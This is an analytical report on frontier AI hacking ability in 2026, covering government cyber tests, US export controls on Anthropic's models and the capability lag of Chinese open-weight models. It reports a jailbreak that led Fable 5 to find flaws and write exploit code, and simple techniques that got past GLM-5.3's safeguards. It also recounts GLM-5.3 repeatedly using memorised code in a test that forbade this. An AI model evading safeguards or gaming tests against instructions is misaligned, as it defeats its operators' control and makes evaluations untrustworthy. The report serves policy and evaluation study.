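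AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public could not expect the same help from the released versions. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. In April AISI had said it planned to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its ranges. Until it publishes results from such a range, the best models' ability to get past alert defenders remains largely unmeasured. Even without that evidence, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

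### Hacking as a by-product of general ability

Models' hacking skill may have grown so quickly because their general skill did. Much of an intrusion is ordinary software work. A model finds a vulnerability the same way it finds a bug, by reading unfamiliar code and looking for a place where the program will do something its author did not intend. It develops an exploit by writing a small program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. Moving through a network takes a system administrator's knowledge and the ability to follow a plan over many steps. Developers want all of these skills in a coding agent that can do a day's work unattended.

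AISI says that if hacking ability is a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. Two findings fit the by-product explanation. AISI's doubling time for hacking, 4.7 months, is close to the 4.2 months it calculated for software work in general. Two competing companies also produced models with similar hacking ability within weeks of each other.

Hacking ability and general ability can grow together without one causing the other. Developers may also train models directly on security work, and OpenAI has a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity. General ability does not always bring the full set of hacking skills, either. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, both general-purpose models, scored zero on Irregular's end-to-end scenarios. Some of the skill may appear only once a model can keep a long operation on course, and specialized training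 may make that happen sooner. Most of the growth in hacking ability is probably a by-product of general improvement, but no published experiment has separated that effect from the effect of direct security training.

If this is right, any state whose companies train strong general models will acquire hacking ability, even if it does not try to. Its intelligence services could start from a commercial product built for programmers, and would not need a secret laboratory or a special collection of attack data. By June 2026, a Chinese open-weight model was only four to seven months behind the American frontier on AISI's hacking tests.

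This makes mutual restraint harder. Even if a government kept a promise not to train models for hacking, its coding models would get better at it. An inspector examining their training might find only legitimate software work. A limit on hacking ability would therefore have to cover general models, which states also want for their economies, or restrict who may use them and for what.

An intelligence service with a good general model still needs people to choose the targets, build an agent framework and keep the operation hidden.

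### Faster work with known methods

Epoch AI found much stronger evidence of progress in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an exploit that let an attacker run any code on the target machine. Mythos Preview often could, even when it had little information about the flaw. On one benchmark of browser flaws, a Mythos model once produced a more reliable exploit than the best one people had made.

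The first organisations to use Mythos Preview mostly said that it did the familiar work of finding flaws faster and more thoroughly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into one's own systems) in less than three weeks. Palo Alto and Cloudflare both noted that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Human attackers do this too, but it takes patience, and defenders often leave minor flaws unrepaired because each one looks harmless.

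These users were Anthropic's partners, and Palo Alto and Cloudflare sell security services, so they had some reason to praise the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Outside experts and several AI tools had already examined curl's code, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

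Curl is an unusually hard case, because earlier searches had left little to find. But the startup AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already chosen the right code to examine, so this does not prove that a small model would have found the same flaws by itself. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

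Reported flaws rose sharply after Mythos Preview's release, but it is unclear how much of the rise came from the model's greater ability. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Measuring the model's contribution would require giving old and new models equal budgets to search the same unexamined code.

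The lack of new methods is only a limited comfort to defenders, because known methods still work against targets that have not fixed the weaknesses they exploit. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, got into some of its targets with common tools. Faster exploit-writing particularly threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, because an attacker who learns of a flaw when its patch comes out has to build a working exploit before the target installs the patch. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

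## April to July 2026: the United States restricts access to its strongest models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to prepare. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing and did not plan a general release, according to Riegler, Schwall and colleagues' *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*. Both companies chose these limits themselves, but in June the US government began to set its own.

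### Three aims of a restriction

A restriction may be meant to keep attackers from using the model. A developer can try to do this with identity checks, account bans and filters that block hacking requests, while still selling the model to almost everyone else.

Restricting access may also be meant to keep rival developers from copying the model. A rival could steal the parameters or use distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Filters against hacking do little to prevent distillation, because harmless answers about programming or mathematics are also useful training material. To prevent copying, the developer has to secure its computers and look for customers who collect outputs in bulk.

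A restriction can also give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. This kind of restriction is meant to be temporary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times that he expected open-source models and Chinese developers to match Mythos's hacking abilities within six to twelve months, Axios reported. On that estimate, the defenders' head start would end between October 2026 and April 2027.

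These aims can conflict. A head start protects more networks if more defenders have the model, but each new user also gives attackers another account to try to steal. A short list of users reduces that risk but leaves out important defenders. In April, even CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, lacked access to Mythos, according to Axios.

### A voluntary review before release

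President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared the signed order with the leaked draft and found only one major change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30.

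Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next. In the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), this period ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public might have to wait longer. News reports often described it as the 30 days before public release.

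The review mainly serves the head start. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order mentions theft by adversaries, but its section on frontier models contains no measures against distillation. A presidential memorandum of 5 June dealt with copying more directly. It instructed defence and intelligence agencies to help industry secure its data centres.

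The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems could become targets if they held sensitive details about the models.

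### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company set the classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the safeguards largely determined whether a user could use it as a very capable hacking tool or only as a general assistant.

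Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

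Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the controls. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries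 of concern, including China and Russia.

Both grounds needed a new reading of the law. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use as an export, although the user never receives a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using rules about particular countries to require licences for the whole world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

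### The government's reasons and the objections

In the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick justified the controls by citing the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*). The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

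Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withholding Fable 5 did not deny Chinese intelligence any ability shown in the Amazon report. Anthropic also argued that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases.

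Anthropic was judging its own product, which it wanted to put back on sale. But it reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted, according to a Tom's Hardware headline cited in *Fable 5 is back* (2026). The government could also have argued that the gap in the safeguards mattered more than the particular flaws, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and nobody could be sure what else the gap would let through. That would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause, but it is a weaker argument for a rule based on nationality. Such a rule would make an honest engineer in Toronto wait for a licence, and a state hacker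 could evade it by opening an account under a false American identity.

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, which was part of the problem. Anthropic later proposed a scale from 0 to 4, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. According to Riegler and colleagues, a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool with comparable software around it can achieve the same result in reasonable time and without extra expertise. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would probably score zero, but Anthropic helped to write the scale after the dispute.

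Riegler and colleagues, who work at Norwegian research institutes, object more generally to regulating hacking ability one model at a time, because that ability also depends on the agent framework. They cite a comparison in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of the tasks on one benchmark, depending on the framework. They still consider restricting models necessary but not sufficient, and want framework developers to have a duty to assess what the whole system can do.

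In allied countries, critics objected most to the lack of warning. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing from Britain, point out that businesses and government users there lost access without notice or any contractual remedy, and that their country's alliance with the United States did not protect them. The directive applied equally to a British hospital's security team and a Russian intelligence officer. Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

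Some American critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the directive part of that feud and described the result as "arbitrary, post-hoc" licensing. There is no direct proof of this motive. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that concern about hacking was at least part of the reason, though OpenAI received a request rather than an export-control order.

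### How access returned

Switching off Mythos 5 also cut off the defenders whom early access was meant to help. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American institutions regained access, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards, stayed off for everyone for several more days. At the end of June many foreign Glasswing partners still had no access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to them.

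The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also refused harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

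1. It will give officials earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release.
2. It will tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

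The first commitment is close to what the executive order had invited developers to do voluntarily. Anthropic says these plans build on nearly two years of work with the government, but it announced them on the day the controls ended. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The executive order had promised that companies would not need such approval.

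### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but the government asked it to start with a limited one. On 26 June the company released the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

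The partners therefore had about twelve days before the government cleared the model for everyone else. Glasswing's first members had nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, and they kept an advantage after that because Fable 5's safeguards blocked most hacking work. Twelve days is enough to try a model and perhaps find some urgent flaws, but the slow patching of the PHP flaw suggests that many organisations would need longer to install the fixes.

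### A framework that nobody outside can read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the administration to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the large, established companies gained an advantage because they had seen a preview and most open-source developers had not.

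The administration has a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities American officials fear most. But that reason does not apply to the length of the review, the rules for choosing trusted partners or a company's right to appeal.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release key documents, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the testers' independence. If the same officials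 can influence both the technical findings and the decision to release a model, a company will find it harder to tell whether a delay is due to the tests or to politics.

Critics on the left and right called the arrangement a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, on the day of OpenAI's limited release, argued that the voluntary order had in effect made approval compulsory. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress made a similar case in August. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public could have it. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure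 and court review.

The description fits the two June cases. OpenAI could in principle have refused the government's request, but two weeks earlier it had seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. It is less clear that every new model needs approval. There is no published rule, so outsiders cannot tell which models the government has reviewed or what would happen to a company that refused.

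In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies have the most at stake in the last question, because without early access they could not start looking for flaws in their own networks until the model was generally released.

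## June to October 2026: how far Chinese models trail American ones

The June export controls covered two American models, but no American order could recall a model that people had already downloaded from a Chinese company. Four days after the directive, the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. If Washington cuts off a foreign intelligence service's access to American models, the service's loss therefore depends on how good such alternatives are. Testers express the gap between Chinese and American models as a capability lag, the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a follower that performs as well.

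In November 2025, Chinese models were clearly weaker at hacking than American ones. That month CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. It solved 40% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, also did better than Kimi, solving 49.5%.

### AISI's comparison in July

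AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on its 70 self-contained hacking tasks and ran each model ten times on TLO, the simulated attack on a corporate network. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

On the self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both Chinese models trailed by more on TLO. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading closed model for hacking.

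AISI estimated the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. V4-Pro's result on TLO implies a lag of more than 7 months, so the newer estimate fits the best Chinese model better than it fits DeepSeek's. AISI has far fewer cyber ranges than self-contained tasks, so it treats the TLO comparison as weaker evidence.

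The Chinese models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but this helps only if some of them succeed. The saving is more useful on short tasks that a model can already do reliably. On the tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

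AISI cautioned that it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it had not tuned its setup for them. It also said the results could not show whether Chinese developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

### Kimi K3 and the last step of an exploit

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, and British and American government testers examined it together within a week. They ran a small set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they called the results preliminary.

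One of the tests was ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can find flaws. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the tasks. The early milestones include crashing the program, and the last and most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

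AISI and CAISI (2026) found that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The difference was greatest at the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 tasks and the leading American models achieved on an average of 20. K3's score came entirely from partial progress, which may be useful to someone with the skill to finish the exploit but is much less useful to anyone else.

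K3 came closer on TLO, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that just over three months before K3's release. The two governments' testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

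K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the true rate is 10%, at least one of 22 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). Even at the $85 that an Opus run cost, 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900.

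That calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If the true success rate is at the bottom of the confidence interval, 22 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding even once. Repeated attempts on one real network are also not independent, because the same missing skill may stop the model each time.

The ExploitBench result is firmer. If the tasks are treated as equally hard, zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, still far below the American models' rate of almost half. But Chrome is one of the best-protected programs in common use, and a model that cannot take it over may still break into a company's neglected web server.

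### What 400 points mean

CAISI combines results from different benchmarks into one rating for hacking ability, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task follows from the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

The formula closely resembles the time-horizon curve but uses an estimated difficulty instead of the time a human needs. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, then scales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, as in chess ratings.

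A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, but not ten times the probability. If the weaker model has a 10% chance, its odds are 1 to 9, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 9, or a 53% chance. If the weaker model has a 50% chance, the stronger one has a 91% chance. The lead makes little practical difference on tasks that both models almost always or almost never solve.

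The method lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests. On this scale, GLM-5.2 rated about the same as Opus 4.6, a model four months older, which agrees with AISI's result on self-contained tasks. K3's rating is less certain than the others because CAISI had to base it on ExploitBench alone.

The gap also varies by kind of ability, which a single number doesn't show. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the model's technical skill on limited tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in, then failed to build on that progress in the remaining steps. Irregular concluded that the model's main weakness was sustaining a long attack, which is consistent with how it stalled on TLO.

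### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. GPT-5.6's first partners also had access for about two weeks before the US government approved a wide launch. OpenAI could still restrict GPT-5.6 after that launch, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once they had the weights.

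Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 and specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. Such a large gain in two months, without a new base model, suggests that direct security training can add a good deal to general progress. But Z.ai also improved the model's general coding, which may explain some of the gain.

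Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, only those two models in Z.ai's comparison beat GLM-5.3, according to Axios. But Z.ai credited the model with anything it achieved in any of three "revisions" of each task, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). It also used a different agent framework from CAISI's. Z.ai's ExploitBench result is therefore not directly comparable with GLM-5.2's 24% in the government test.

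Outside testers still found a marked improvement in GLM-5.3. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to the Reuters report *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). In the successful runs, it moved through simulated networks, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but that alone does not explain so large a difference.

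In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. On that measure, a Chinese open-weight model had almost caught up about four months after Mythos Preview was announced, sooner than the six to twelve months Amodei had predicted. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open release. But CAISI, which sells no models, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

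Epoch AI then tried GLM-5.3 on a task close to what real attackers do. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix and work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this and produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. The result shows that an open-weight model could now turn a flaw in a major browser into a working exploit, but not how GLM-5.3 would have done on the ExploitBench tasks that K3 failed, which target Chrome's engine.

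Irregular also found that models' memory of open-source code affects many tests of bug-finding. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could help it notice what Irregular had changed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further test in which Irregular explicitly forbade this, but the model repeatedly did it anyway. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the problem makes both sides' scores less reliable without clearly favouring the Chinese models. A model that ignores instructions is also a risk to its operator, especially in espionage, where one unauthorised action could expose an operation.

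### Rankings from companies that sell security

Commercial tests have sometimes put the Chinese models closer to the American ones than the government tests do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June two security companies each found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models, Graphistry on investigating incidents and Semgrep on finding vulnerabilities. These skills are narrower than running an intrusion from beginning to end, and GLM-5.2's weakness appeared mainly in long attacks, so the commercial results and Irregular's can both be right.

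Counts of discovered flaws are a poor way to rank models because they depend on how much software each company searched, how much it spent and what it counted as a flaw. A weaker model with a larger budget could easily report more flaws than a stronger one. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious, and the Beijing firm 360 says its agent has found close to 1,000. Anthropic says partners using Mythos Preview have found more than 10,000.

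Booz Allen Hamilton, a large contractor to the US government, has its own ranking of models, the Cyber Weapon Index, which follows an attack through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network. The company's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that a leading model can now carry out the whole sequence against a real network, and that both American and Chinese models have meaningful offensive ability. It also argues that testing a model without its framework and tools understates the danger. The company recommends faster investment in AI for attack and defence, from which it could expect to earn money, but its point about frameworks is sound, and AISI's and RAND's results support it. Booz Allen soon had to add results for newly released models, which replaced some of the original positions in the ranking.

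### Kimi K3.1 Pro on better-defended networks

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than TLO. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine on these ranges ran real-time antivirus software and that the builders had switched off weak login methods.

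K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small corporate network, in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reported that K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version of that network. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better, but the results make it unlikely that the Chinese model was far behind. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) put the cost of each successful attack with K3.1 Pro at about $42.

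*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. AISI nevertheless found that the model refused none of AISI's tasks and performed as well as an American model that the US government had briefly put under export control. If Moonshot did remove much of that data, much of the remaining ability must have come from general skill in coding and planning. That supports the view that hacking ability is largely a by-product of general skill, although GLM-5.3 shows that targeted training can add to it.

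Mythos 5 was no longer the best American model by then. The same month K3.1 Pro became publicly available to download, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which reliably broke into Zero Energy.

### The lag in months and the lag in ability

The estimates since early 2026 are fairly close together. The table also includes Lyptus Research's result for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, as reported by Clark.

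| Chinese model | Tester | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Lyptus Research | Time horizon for hacking | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Level with Opus 4.5 on self-contained tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Level with Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Level with Opus 4.5 on TLO | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Behind leading American systems | About 4 months |
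| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Level with Mythos 5 on new ranges | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

The two figures for GLM-5.3 may disagree less than they seem to. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places the model where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. In late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the same finding as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before October is March or April, which is four to five months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The lag that defenders see is therefore shortest on the day of a Chinese release, and it grows by a month every month until the next Chinese model appears.

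The lag can shorten without the difference in ability shrinking, because the leading models have been improving faster. Dividing the lag by the doubling time of hacking ability gives the lag in doublings, and two raised to that power is how many times longer the leader's time horizon is than the follower's. The first and last rows below use the doubling time that AISI was reporting in each period.

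| Lag | Doubling time | Lag in doublings | Leader's horizon compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 6–10 months | 8 months | 0.75–1.25 | 1.7–2.4 times |
| 2025: 6–10 months | 4.7 months | 1.3–2.1 | 2.4–4.4 times |
| 2026: 4–7 months | 4.7 months | 0.85–1.5 | 1.8–2.8 times |

From the first row to the last, the lag in months shrank by about a third, while the lag in ability stayed about the same or grew slightly. This assumes that ability grows exponentially and that the lag and the doubling time describe the same kind of hacking. The second assumption holds only partly, because the upper end of the 2026 lag comes from TLO, while the doubling times come from self-contained tasks.

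The choice of doubling time matters even more. AISI based its estimate of 4.7 months on progress since late 2024, so it covers 2025 too. The middle row applies that estimate to both years, and on that basis the Chinese models did narrow the gap in ability. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the 4.7-month trend in the months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, so the last row probably understates the American lead in June 2026. The lag in months clearly shortened after 2025, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether the lag in ability did too.

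Lyptus' result is easier to interpret because the lag and the doubling time come from the same study. GLM-5 trailed by 5.7 months, and the leading models' horizon also took 5.7 months to double, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model.

### Hidden ability and missing defenders

Some researchers think the government tests are unfair to the Chinese models. A general-purpose framework may understate what an unfamiliar model can do. Leaving out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10% when CAISI tested it on mathematics. Iozzo found in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder programs, but that a good framework closed most of the difference. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports a private test of ten break-in scenarios in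 which GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. According to *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, V4-Pro added little by itself but improved the results when testers combined it with GLM-5.1. An intelligence service could also combine models.

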